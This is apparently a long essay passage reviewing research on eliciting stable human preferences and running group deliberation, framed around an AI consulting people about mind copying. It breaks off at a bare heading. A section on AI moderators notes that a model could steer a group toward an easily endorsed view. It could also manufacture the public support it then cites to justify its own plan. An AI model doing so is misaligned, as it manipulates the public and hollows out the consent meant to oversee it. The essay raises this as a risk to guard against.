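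Unstable answers can still cause harm even when people have a right to decide. If someone would say yes to one description of copying and no to another, an AI that showed them only the first would have a weak claim to their permission. When people change their minds about an inheritance, the law follows their last valid will, but a forty-year plan has no obvious equivalent.

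## Trials of ways to question one person

Averaging over several methods removes some of the errors in people's answers. An AI could also try to get better answers by asking in a way that helps people work out what they think. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly with bets and consumer goods. A good method should make people's answers more consistent when they answer again, and less dependent on how the question is asked. Before an AI uses a method to ask about copied minds, the method should also have worked on something new to the people answering.

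### Building a value from its parts

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that surveys asking for a single overall price demand too much of people. In their view, people have strong feelings about lakes and wildlife but don't hold those feelings as sums of money. They describe an experiment in which people compared deaths from various causes with a standard loss to society, saying how many times better or worse each death was. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The groups rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 and 0.89 times the standard, which implies a cost of $910,000 in the first group and $8,900 in the second. The two groups agreed closely about which deaths were worse (their average ratings across 34 causes of death had a correlation of 0.94), but the dollar values differed by a factor of about 100.

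If people have no price in mind, the survey has to help them build one. Gregory and colleagues compare a good survey designer to an architect rather than an archaeologist, and they want the building done in the open. Their procedure comes from decision analysis, a set of techniques for helping people choose between complicated options. To value the damage to a polluted lake, an analyst would go through four steps:

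1. Meet three to ten groups with different interests, such as environmentalists and local businesses, and list everything about the lake that matters to them. Break each item down until it has a simple measure, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach.
2. Have people score each measure from 0 to 100 over a fixed range, and say how much each range matters compared with the others. Check these weights against one another. Someone who says that A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, should agree that A matters eight times as much as C.
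3. Multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. One known price, such as the value of a ton of fish to a fishery, converts the total into dollars.
4. Change the scores and weights to see which of them affect the answer.

An AI could do the same for copied minds, without the dollars. Suppose someone cares about surviving death, the security of their family's home and savings, and having simple laws, with weights of 8, 4 and 1. On these measures, allowing copying scores 80, 20 and 40, and banning it scores 0, 90 and 80. Then:

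value of allowing = (8 × 80 + 4 × 20 + 1 × 40) / 13 = 58.5

value of banning = (8 × 0 + 4 × 90 + 1 × 80) / 13 = 33.8

If the person cares equally about survival and family security, the weights become 4, 4 and 1, and both options score 48.9. Their verdict therefore depends on whether survival matters more to them than their family's security. That question is still hard, but it is clearer than whether the world should allow copying.

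The method also separates forecasts from values. Experts estimate how many fish will die, and the public only has to say how much dead fish matter. Someone could therefore reject a forecast about copying without changing their weights, and the AI could identify whether they disagreed with the forecast or the weights.

Gregory and colleagues defend the method mostly as good procedure, because they think no monetary value exists for the result to match. They do cite research in which simple combinations of people's judgments about the parts of something accurately predicted the known value of the whole. But people give the weights in answer to questions too, so the wording of the questions and the list of measures could affect the weights. Gregory and colleagues also suggest that the analyst go back to groups that disagree and see whether small changes to their scores and weights would bring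 their totals closer. This might help settle a dispute, but the analyst would have produced some of the agreement.

The timing of the questions also matters. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had 28 students rate features of a job, such as a cubicle or a short commute, before and immediately after choosing between two imaginary job offers. After the choice, their ratings favored the chosen job more strongly. A week later, the ratings had returned to roughly their original levels. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the ratings went back within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups.

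The weights returned less fully to their original levels. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average importance people gave to factors that counted against the job they chose fell from 5.7 to 4.6 during the decision, and was still 4.8 a week later. An AI should therefore collect people's weights before it shows them the plans. If it asked someone to explain an approval they had just given, they would probably give stronger reasons than they had an hour earlier.

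### Practice on hard choices

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested whether experience steadies people's preferences about something new. Their 84 students listened to unpleasant noises, which varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned toward the students' pay. The students began with 20 rounds of one of four kinds of experience:

- reading descriptions of noises
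- reading the descriptions and hearing the noises
- making easy choices between two noises that differed only in points, and hearing the chosen noise
- making hard choices, in which a noise with one advantage had some other drawback, and hearing the chosen noise

Everyone then made 45 hard choices between new noises, said how sure they were of each choice, and finally divided 100 points among the noises to show how much they liked each one.

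Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student had chosen a noise that they later rated below the alternative. Because this compares choices with ratings, a violation could reflect either an unsteady preference or a difference between the two methods. Violations fell significantly over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had started with hard choices. Among students who had started by hearing noises without choosing, they fell from 35% to 21%. The students who started with hard choices may have already learned what they liked. But the groups' total numbers of violations did not differ significantly in the planned comparisons, so the evidence that hard choices work better is weak.

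The effect on confidence was clearer. Students who started with easy choices were much surer of their later answers than students who started with hard ones, but if anything less consistent. Answering twenty easy questions seems to have led them to think the subject was easy.

In another of the studies, 39 students chose among three microwave ovens 12 times and then rated all the ovens. The share of choices that contradicted the ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Random choices would contradict the ratings up to two-thirds of the time, so the students began close to chance. Part of the improvement may come from collecting the ratings at the end, since they would match later choices better than earlier ones even if students' preferences were only drifting.

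Practice can also change what people want. Hoeffler and Ariely point out that most people dislike their first sip of beer and come to like bitter beers after drinking for a while, which is different from discovering a preference they already had. Practice also doesn't always remove the effect of an arbitrary starting point, as the scream experiment showed. But in 2008 the economist Ian Bateman and colleagues reported a survey in which people valued a series of public goods. With practice, their answers moved toward what standard theory predicts, and the usual distortions caused by an opening price disappeared.

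The students who had only read about the noises were unsure of their first real choices and took the longest to make them, even after reading 20 descriptions. An AI asking about copied minds can offer only descriptions, but it could still give people hard choices between described futures. Those choices would probably teach them more than questions with obvious answers.

### Showing people their contradictions

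If someone's answers conflict, an AI can point this out and let them decide what to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this approach with 110 people, mostly undergraduates, in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first showed people simple rules about choosing, such as "if you pick A over B and B over C, we pick A over C for you", and offered to apply each one. They also offered the opposite of each rule, such as picking C over A, to catch people who would agree to anything. About 85% accepted each rule, and about 10% accepted each opposite.

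People then made 33 choices between bets that made the rules easy to break. Accepting a rule did not help them follow it. Those who accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who turned it down broke it 24% of the time. Finally, the researchers showed each person the rules they had accepted but broken, one at a time, next to the choices that broke them. People could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and every decision could affect their pay.

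Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only one of the sensible rules, independence. Under this rule, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.

| Rule that people had accepted and broken | Contradictions | Changed their choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
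| Six sensible rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, people mostly changed their choices to fit sensible rules and dropped nonsensical rules, which suggests that many were correcting what they saw as a mistake. Online, people changed their choices to fit the nonsensical rule exactly as often as the sensible one. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to noisier answers and poorer understanding, but a company using this procedure would probably run it online too. The screen may have been a new influence on many of the online participants.

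Two studies from 2026 found fewer mistakes. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They found good evidence that people see violations as mistakes, but only for two of the six rules. One is the rule about A, B and C above. The other is that someone who picks A from three options should still pick it when one of the others is removed. They suggest that people may not recognize when they have broken the more complicated rules, even when shown the contradiction.

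Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the nonsensical rules had made the sensible ones look better than they are. They left out the nonsensical rules, let everyone revise, including people who had not accepted a rule, and used choices between bets where people might have a good reason to break the rules. In one choice, the better bet has a 38% chance of paying nothing and the worse one a 42% chance, while their chances of paying €30 are equal. But there is a 20% chance that the better bet pays nothing while the worse one pays €30, and someone who hates regret might choose the worse one to avoid that. About 70% of the violations that could be clearly classified were intentional, and 30% were mistakes. More people broke each of the four rules on purpose than by mistake, except for the rule in this example.

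These studies' results seem to differ partly because of their designs. People defended more of their choices when the design gave them a reason to break the rules, so whether a revision looks like a repair depends partly on which reasons people saw. To tell whether a revision is a repair or the result of a new influence, an AI would need to show people the case for keeping their original answer as well as the case for changing it, then ask again some weeks later. Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory sessions lasted about an hour, so we can't tell from them whether people would have kept their revisions.

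Better evidence supports showing people two descriptions of the same thing. In an earlier study that Herweg and colleagues summarize, people chose between bets described in two equivalent ways, then saw both descriptions together. On average, they revised their choices so that the two agreed. This method directly addresses the effects of wording, but it works only if everyone accepts that the descriptions are equivalent.

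For copied minds, an AI would mostly find conflicts among a person's own opinions, not violations of a formal rule. Someone might believe that adults should be free to copy their minds, that a copy should have an equal claim to the original's home, and that copying should never cost children any of their inheritance. They can't have all three, and would probably want to know that. The AI would influence the result by choosing which conflicts to point out. A person who learns of only one conflict may resolve it by giving up a belief they would have kept if they had seen the others.

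### Judging options side by side

People often value things differently when they see them together than when they see them separately. The psychologist Christopher Hsee compared two secondhand dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the smaller one, and people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

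Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, found a preference reversal between consumer goods and a public good, cleaner air. When people said how much they would pay for each improvement, their answers favored upgrades to consumer goods, such as a better camera, over cleaner air. When they chose between the two, they leaned more toward cleaner air. The choice questions included which improvement they would pay more for, so the difference isn't only due to leaving out money.

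Judging futures side by side gives people more information than judging each one alone. This seems to help them judge the size of a future, which is hard to judge in isolation. But people live in one world at a time, so a difference that stands out in a comparison may hardly matter in daily life. Students in the Midwest, for example, overestimated how much happier they would be in California. People's judgments also depend on which futures they compare. A world of copied minds may look appealing next to a future with no medical progress and frightening next to the present.

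Side-by-side questions are therefore better at revealing that the way of asking affects the answer than at removing that effect. If an AI asks about the options both side by side and separately, and gets different answers, the person's view depends on the comparison.

### Choices, written instructions and interviews

People could also write down what they want instead of answering questions. Ellis and Huang had 267 participants choose one bet from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and later make 13 similar choices themselves. The AI matched 74% of the later choices when it had the earlier choices, 71% when it had the instructions, and 65% when it had no information about the person.

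The AI's score also depended on which choices it saw. Two easy choices raised it only to 68%, but two hard ones helped as much as the prompt, as did two from sets designed to expose common inconsistencies. An observer seems to learn more from hard choices, and the person making them may too.

The prompts people wrote did worse mainly because of what they left out. Ellis and Huang had a language model write instructions based on each person's 13 choices, and these scored 73%, about as well as the choices themselves. The model's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. Excluding ties, 56% of people picked the method that worked better for them, which is not significantly better than chance.

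This trial measured success by how well the AI predicted more choices of the same kind, which favors learning from choices over learning from written instructions. If choosing between bets brings out a bias that writing doesn't, the AI that learned from choices will copy the bias and score higher for it. The result shows that people's choices help predict similar choices, but not that they reflect people's values better than written instructions do.

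The choices and the prompt also pointed to different bets in about a quarter of cases. When Ellis and Huang gave both to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it followed the prompt in 67% of these cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. Neither the participants nor the researchers had told the models which to prefer, so in effect, whether people's words or their actions counted for more depended on how the companies had trained the models.

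Belinda Li and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model could interview people to draw out what they leave unsaid. Their model asked open-ended questions or showed people borderline cases. They judged the method by how well the model could then predict people's decisions, and reported that it was often more informative than people's own prompts or labeled examples. They also reported that people found it less effort and that it raised considerations people had not thought of beforehand.

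Raising new considerations could be the main benefit of such an interview or its main problem. Someone who had never thought about inheritance would probably be grateful to hear about it before approving a law on copying. But the model selects which considerations to raise, just as the researchers who wrote the extinction reminder chose to mention the long future. Asking people to confirm a summary at the end would be a weak safeguard, because Wu's participants rarely objected when their answers were swapped. A fair trial would have two models interview similar groups of people, each steering in an opposite direction, and check whether the groups' opinions ended up further apart than they began.

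### Letting people say they don't know

The simplest change to a survey is to offer a "don't know" option. As Smith's example showed, many more people say they don't know when a survey offers that answer. If most of these extra people held no view, removing them should make the remaining answers more consistent over time. In 2002 Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested this with nine experiments in three household surveys and found that leaving out the option did not make answers less consistent. The option attracted people with less education and people putting in little effort, and more people chose it later in the survey. It probably removed some people who had a view but didn't want to make the effort to state it.

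Refusing to answer one type of question also doesn't prove that someone has no view. Gregory and colleagues cite a survey in which 35% of people either refused to name a price for cleaner air or said they would pay nothing, but reported on other scales that they valued it strongly, so an AI would be badly wrong to record them as indifferent.

Even so, a "don't know" option is worth offering to people who have to live with the result. Someone who answers "don't know" when asked whether to allow copying has not given permission, but might appear to have done so if they had to pick yes or no.

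Asking people how sure they are gives a little more information. In the small retest of chatbot answers, people repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, though the gap could be due to chance. But in Hoeffler and Ariely's work, the participants who had made easy choices were the most confident without being the most consistent, and Ellis and Huang's participants greatly overestimated how much better their chosen method was. Confidence may work best for comparing one person's answers to similar questions. It is a poor way to weight different people's answers, since someone can be sure only because they have never seen a hard case.

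### How the methods compare

The table lists the methods from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Method | Steadier answers | Less dependent on wording or method | Tried on something unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing people their contradictions | More consistent for simple rules; long-term effect unknown | Some evidence, when people see both descriptions | No, bets |
| Practice on hard choices | Yes, within one session | Choices and ratings agree more | Yes, new noises that people could hear |
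| Collecting choices instead of instructions | Slightly better predictions of later choices | No, the test used the same kind of choice | No, bets |
| Interviews by a language model | Better predictions of people's decisions | Untested, and the model may introduce its own slant | Everyday tasks |
| Structured trade-offs | Built-in consistency checks | Untested, but people can inspect the weights | Proposed for environmental damage |
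| Side-by-side judgment | No clear gain | No, but it reveals the difference | Cleaner air |
| "Don't know" options | No gain in the household surveys | No gain in the household surveys | Ordinary survey topics |

Showing people their contradictions is the only method with a fair claim to improve validity as well as reliability, because people look at their earlier answer and reject it. That claim holds only for simple rules and attentive people, and the 2026 studies have weakened it. Practice improves only reliability, apart from bringing choices and ratings into closer agreement. Collecting choices improves prediction, which is closer to reliability than to validity.

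Structured trade-offs would rank higher if methods were judged by how well they suit an unprecedented future. People give weights to things they already care about, such as survival and their family's security, and someone else makes the forecast. Their feelings about these things are also much older than their opinions on copying minds. A good trial would give different groups different descriptions of copied minds, take some of the participants through the procedure, and check whether their weights agreed a month later. If the weights didn't agree, the procedure would have made people's answers more detailed without making them more stable.

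## Trials of group deliberation

Someone who answers an AI's questions alone can draw only on what they already know and what the AI mentions. In a group, a parent might bring up inheritance and a nurse patients too ill to agree to copying, and each would have to answer the other's objections. Political scientists have organized discussions like this for decades and measured how much people's opinions change. But a group also exposes people to social pressure, lopsided arguments and the influence of whoever runs the discussion.

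### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think about an issue if it had time, good information and a chance to argue. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps:

1. Organizers recruit a random sample of the public and survey it before anyone has seen any material.
2. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the topic checks a briefing that gives the arguments for and against each proposal.
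3. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend. Organizers assign them at random to small groups, whose moderators must not reveal their own views.
4. Each group agrees on questions, and experts with opposing views answer them in front of everyone.
5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again in private, without voting or trying to reach agreement.

People's opinions can also change over a few weeks because of the news. Organizers therefore recruit a control group, which answers both surveys at about the same times but gets no briefing and has no organized discussion. The effect of the event is the change among participants minus the change in the control group. In one poll, participating Democrats' average rating of the Republican Party on a scale of warmth rose from 19.49 to 32.56, while the rating among Democrats in the control group went from 21.75 to 21.06. So:

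effect = (32.56 − 19.49) − (21.06 − 21.75) = 13.76

The difference between participants and the control group includes the effects of the briefing, the discussions, the experts and a weekend in a hotel with strangers, and comparing the two groups cannot separate them. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls that separated some of these effects, in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

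### America in One Room

The warmth ratings come from America in One Room, a poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019, with a control group of 844. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. Republicans and Democrats began far apart on 26 of them, with many members of the two parties at opposite ends of the scale. The table shows some of the largest shifts.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
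|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

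The parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the change was significant compared with the control group. People who began at 0 or 10 moved toward each other on all 26. Random error would produce some of this movement, since someone at the end of a scale can only move inward, but it was still significant compared with similar people in the control group.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again ten months later (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The last column is calculated from their averages.

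| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later | Share of the change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | About 30% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | About 15% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | About 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | Nearly all |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |

Even the changes that remained seem to vanish when compared with the control group. The researchers reply that the poll still serves its purpose, because the public's recommendation is what people think when the arguments are fresh, and people naturally forget the arguments later and go back to their usual news sources. This is a good defense for a parliament that votes the following month, but it is less helpful to an AI with a forty-year plan, which would be acting on opinions that the deliberators had, on average, largely abandoned within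 a year. However, people gave the later opinions during a bitter election campaign, which may have distorted them, so the return to earlier opinions doesn't show which set is closer to what people value.

The weekend may also have had a large, lasting effect. A year later, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. The researchers attribute the difference to greater political engagement, and they found that the two groups had remained comparable in demographics and party membership. Some readers will wonder whether the event was as neutral as intended. If it was, the result suggests that a deliberation can change people's behavior long after their answers to the questions they discussed have moved back toward where they started.

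Changes lasted better in a later online event about election rules. *America in One Room*, a report on the event by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, shows that support for restoring the vote to people released from prison rose from 50% to 65% and was still 58% three months later. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters at the polls rose from 49% to 72%, then fell to 59%. About half of each change remained. But the event's organizers wrote the report, and it covers only policy changes that were still significant after three months, so it doesn't show how many others faded.

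### Deliberations about AI

Stanford has also run deliberative polls about AI with Meta, the owner of Facebook. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) covers a poll of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed what principles should guide how generative AI engages with users. The lab's 2025 report of the same title covers an October 2024 forum on how AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, should personalize what they do and interact with users.

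Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, took part in a November 2025 forum with 503 people in the United States and India. Participants discussed how people should use AI agents and where agents are most valuable, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion, they were open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring an agent to get approval before it completes an action. They also preferred agents that ask users about their cultural norms to agents that make assumptions. The announcement of these results gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how much the deliberation changed people's views.

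In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on proposals in a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

Citizens' panels, by contrast, aim for shared recommendations. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries met three times to discuss democracy and technology, including AI, and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Such a list doesn't show how far or in which direction anyone's opinion moved.

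The forums run with Meta asked how AI products should behave, and the Colorado poll asked how the law should regulate algorithms. None of these questions was about a radically different world. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity, independent of governments and AI companies, to consider how fast the most advanced AI should develop. That question is much closer to one about an unprecedented future, but no assembly has yet shown whether people's answers to it would be stable.

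### A language model that drafts the group's view

Discussion among thousands of people needs many moderators, which is one reason researchers have turned to AI. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his work on public debate. Participants write their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts statements the group might accept. A second model predicts how strongly people will endorse each draft. Participants then criticize the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

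The trial involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a review of such tools, reports that participants rated the AI's statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements, and that the system took account of dissenting views instead of simply siding with the majority.

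People may prefer a statement because it describes their views accurately or because it is well written and hard to object to. The second model predicts endorsement, which both qualities would raise. The choice blindness experiments suggest that people often accept a fluent account of their opinion even when it is wrong. The Habermas Machine also looks for common ground, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. This kind of acceptance may be enough for a group that needs to move on, but an AI that treated the statement as the group's settled preference would be overinterpreting it.

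Other critics object to the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never made consensus its aim. The system can also describe exactly where a group agrees and disagrees. That would be more useful for a question about copied minds, where half the group might care most about survival and the other half about the claims of family members.

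Later work has tried to reduce the effort of deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators save time for organizers but not for participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. People would then never hear the arguments, and the outcome would depend on how well each representative predicted what its person would have come to think. If people construct their views during a discussion, there may be nothing definite to predict.

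### How an AI moderator could produce the view it reports

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far an AI instructed to persuade can move people's opinions. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

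Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions 4.7 points more than the control conversation did, and professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points more. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, and 9.7 points after coaching that let them study the AI that had beaten them. The AI systems moved opinions about 13 points. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

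The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation on average, down from about 37. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

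America in One Room raised Republicans' average support for protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children from 4.64 to 6.11 out of 10, or about 15 points on a 100-point scale. A quarter of an hour with an AI that argued for one side moved people's opinions almost as far as a weekend of balanced discussion. The comparison is rough because the issues and the people were different, but it means that a large shift in opinion does not show that people weighed both sides.

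Whether the shift lasts doesn't settle the matter either. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The Dallas participants' opinions had also mostly returned to what they were before, after ten months.

Moderators are instructed to help people discuss an issue, not to persuade them, so these results don't show that AI moderators change opinions. But a moderator could do so by choosing which argument to raise next, supplying facts when a discussion stalls, or summarizing what people have said, much as an interviewing model could by choosing which considerations to mention. If developers train a moderator to produce summaries that people endorse, its scores can improve because it describes the group more accurately or because it steers the group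 toward a view that is easy to endorse, and the training data would look the same either way. An AI seeking approval for its own plan would have a further conflict of interest, because it could create the public support it then cited as its reason to go ahead.

One safeguard is to limit the AI to human speed and length, since that removed its advantage over expert persuaders. The AI would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, which is a lot of influence for a chair who is meant to be neutral.

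### Objections to deliberation and the evidence on them

Sunstein's law of group polarization predicts that discussion will push people further toward the side they already favor. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments people hear support their side, and they also adjust their views to fit in. Fishkin and colleagues accept that this happens in everyday conversation but argue that random groups and balanced briefings prevent it, and the Dallas results support them. But the parties moved significantly closer on only 5 of the 21 proposals that did not start with extreme partisan division. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that the parties converged on the 26 divisive proposals because partisans had never seriously considered the other side's arguments. Most people have heard few arguments on either side about copied minds, so there is less reason to expect discussion to bring them together.

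The choice of briefing material is a harder problem. The moderators in Dallas tried to cover every argument in the briefing, so whoever wrote it largely set the agenda. Despite the organizers' efforts at balance, opinions on immigration moved strongly toward sympathy for immigrants. Opinions on the economy moved to the right, which is some evidence against a general liberal slant, since that would probably have moved every issue the same way. The briefing could still have been slanted differently on different issues. Balance is hard to define for an unprecedented future. A committee can find Republicans and Democrats to check a briefing on taxes, but whoever writes a briefing on copied minds would have to decide what the sides are.

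The design of deliberative polls addresses social pressure better than it addresses other objections. Participants never vote in front of one another, and they give their final answers confidentially. More than 90% strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Participants can still be won over by someone they have come to like over a weekend, but hearing from people affected by a policy is part of the purpose. Participants have less protection against pressure to conform when a panel must agree on recommendations or a mediator searches for a shared statement.

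Small samples are a limitation even in large polls. With 52 participants, as in the Colorado sample, the margin of error on an evenly divided question is about 14 percentage points either way. With 526 it is about 4 points, but people who spend a weekend talking to one another also influence one another. A standard correction is:

effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of people, m is the size of each group, and ρ is the similarity of answers within a group, where 0 means members of the same group are no more alike than strangers. The groups in Dallas averaged about 13 people. If ρ were 0.05, an invented figure, the 526 participants would provide as much information as about 329 people who had deliberated separately.

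### Separate groups with different materials

Researchers can test whether discussion uncovers a view that people's values already supported or creates a new one by giving separate groups different but fair briefings. The groups should reach similar conclusions, largely regardless of briefing or moderator, if discussion uncovers the view, and conclusions that vary with the briefing if discussion creates it.

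Suppose supporters and opponents of copying minds each write an honest briefing on the subject. Organizers randomly assign 250 people to each briefing, and each group has its own moderators and experts. At first, 40% of each group would allow copying. If support rises to 60% among those who read the supporters' briefing and 58% among those who read the opponents', both groups changed their views a lot, but the choice of briefing hardly mattered. If support ends at 65% and 35% respectively, the answer depended on the briefing, and an AI that ran only one of these deliberations would have reported a clear public view that it had mostly created itself.

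Even with 250 people in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 9 points, or 11 after correcting for influence within groups. A smaller real difference could go undetected, so the AI should not treat the absence of a significant gap as proof of agreement.

If the halves disagree, the organizers could exchange the briefings and let the discussions continue. If the halves then agree, each was probably missing information that the other had. If they still disagree, the order in which people heard the arguments shaped their conclusions, as one would expect if they were constructing their preferences during the discussion. Philosophers disagree about whether a view formed in a fair discussion should count for less than one people already held, but an AI should at least know which kind it has been given.

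Agreement between groups is informative only to the extent that the groups are independent. The roughly forty groups in Dallas shared one briefing and one set of experts, so agreement among them would show only that their discussions had not diverged by chance. If the same language model moderated every group or wrote every briefing, any slant in the model would affect all the groups in the same way.

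The closest thing to such a test on AI comes from two projects that used different methods. Participants in the November 2025 forum wanted agents to get approval before completing risky actions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports a separate survey in which people preferred systems that ask permission before acting, even if that makes them slower. The agreement is encouraging, although the Collective Intelligence Project also helped check the forum's briefing. But both projects asked about software that people can already try, which is much easier to agree on than a world of copied minds.

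## Rival accounts of what an answer is evidence of

Researchers can agree on all the data about how people answer questions about copied minds and still disagree about what the answers reveal. One may think that a person who says yes to copying already had that wish, and another that the survey created it. Researchers and philosophers hold at least six positions on this, and an AI would respond differently to the same answer depending on which position it accepted.

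### Inherent preferences beneath noisy answers

Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow*, accepts that context often affects what people choose but thinks psychologists have concluded too much from this. He argues that people find it hard to judge absolute amounts and trade-offs, so they use whatever comparison is available, and that some famous experiments used unusual tasks that encouraged this. In his view, people also have inherent preferences, dispositions that "reside within a person over an extended period, even before being tested". These can concern things that don't exist yet, and they have the most influence when people experience a thing instead of reading about it.

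If Simonson is right, people may already have preferences about copied minds that no survey has measured. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, suggest how that could happen. People could not have had a preference for the motion-sensing controller of the Wii, a games console, before Nintendo released it, but many may have had a strong taste for lifelike games, which became a preference for the Wii when they tried it. Someone's attachment to their own survival, or to there being only one of them, might similarly become a preference about copying.

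Kivetz and colleagues also point out that some experiments cited as evidence against stable preferences depend on people having them. A shop can sell more of a $30 kettle by placing it next to a $35 kettle that is no better. This works only because shoppers already prefer to pay less.

They cite a 1993 model by Tversky and Simonson that combines the two kinds of preference:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

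Here v(x) is the value that option x has for someone in any context, g(x, S) is the value it gains or loses from being in the option set S, and θ is the weight of context. The same formula can describe the effect of wording. Suppose allowing copying has a v of 2, and g is 3 when the question is about survival and −5 when it is about inheritance. If θ is 0.2, the totals are 2.6 and 1, so the person approves both times. If θ is 1, the totals are 5 and −3, so the person approves when asked about survival and disapproves when asked about inheritance.

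An AI that accepted this account would look for ways of asking that make θ small. But researchers can observe only V. Every question has some wording and context, so to separate v from the rest they have to assume that one context adds nothing. Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is hard to test or disprove the claim that a particular choice came from an inherent preference. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, calls his concept of inherent preferences unclear and argues that constructed preferences can be stable too. It adds that context can change how an experience feels as well as how people expect it to feel, so even people who have tried something might not reveal a preference free of context.

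The account would be doubtful if experience often failed to settle people's preferences. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Tom Sawyer* studies are some evidence of such failures, since people sometimes couldn't tell whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it. The same evidence counts against Plott's discovered preference hypothesis. Unprecedented futures also pose a practical problem, because people would get the experience only after making the decision.

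### Fischhoff's question

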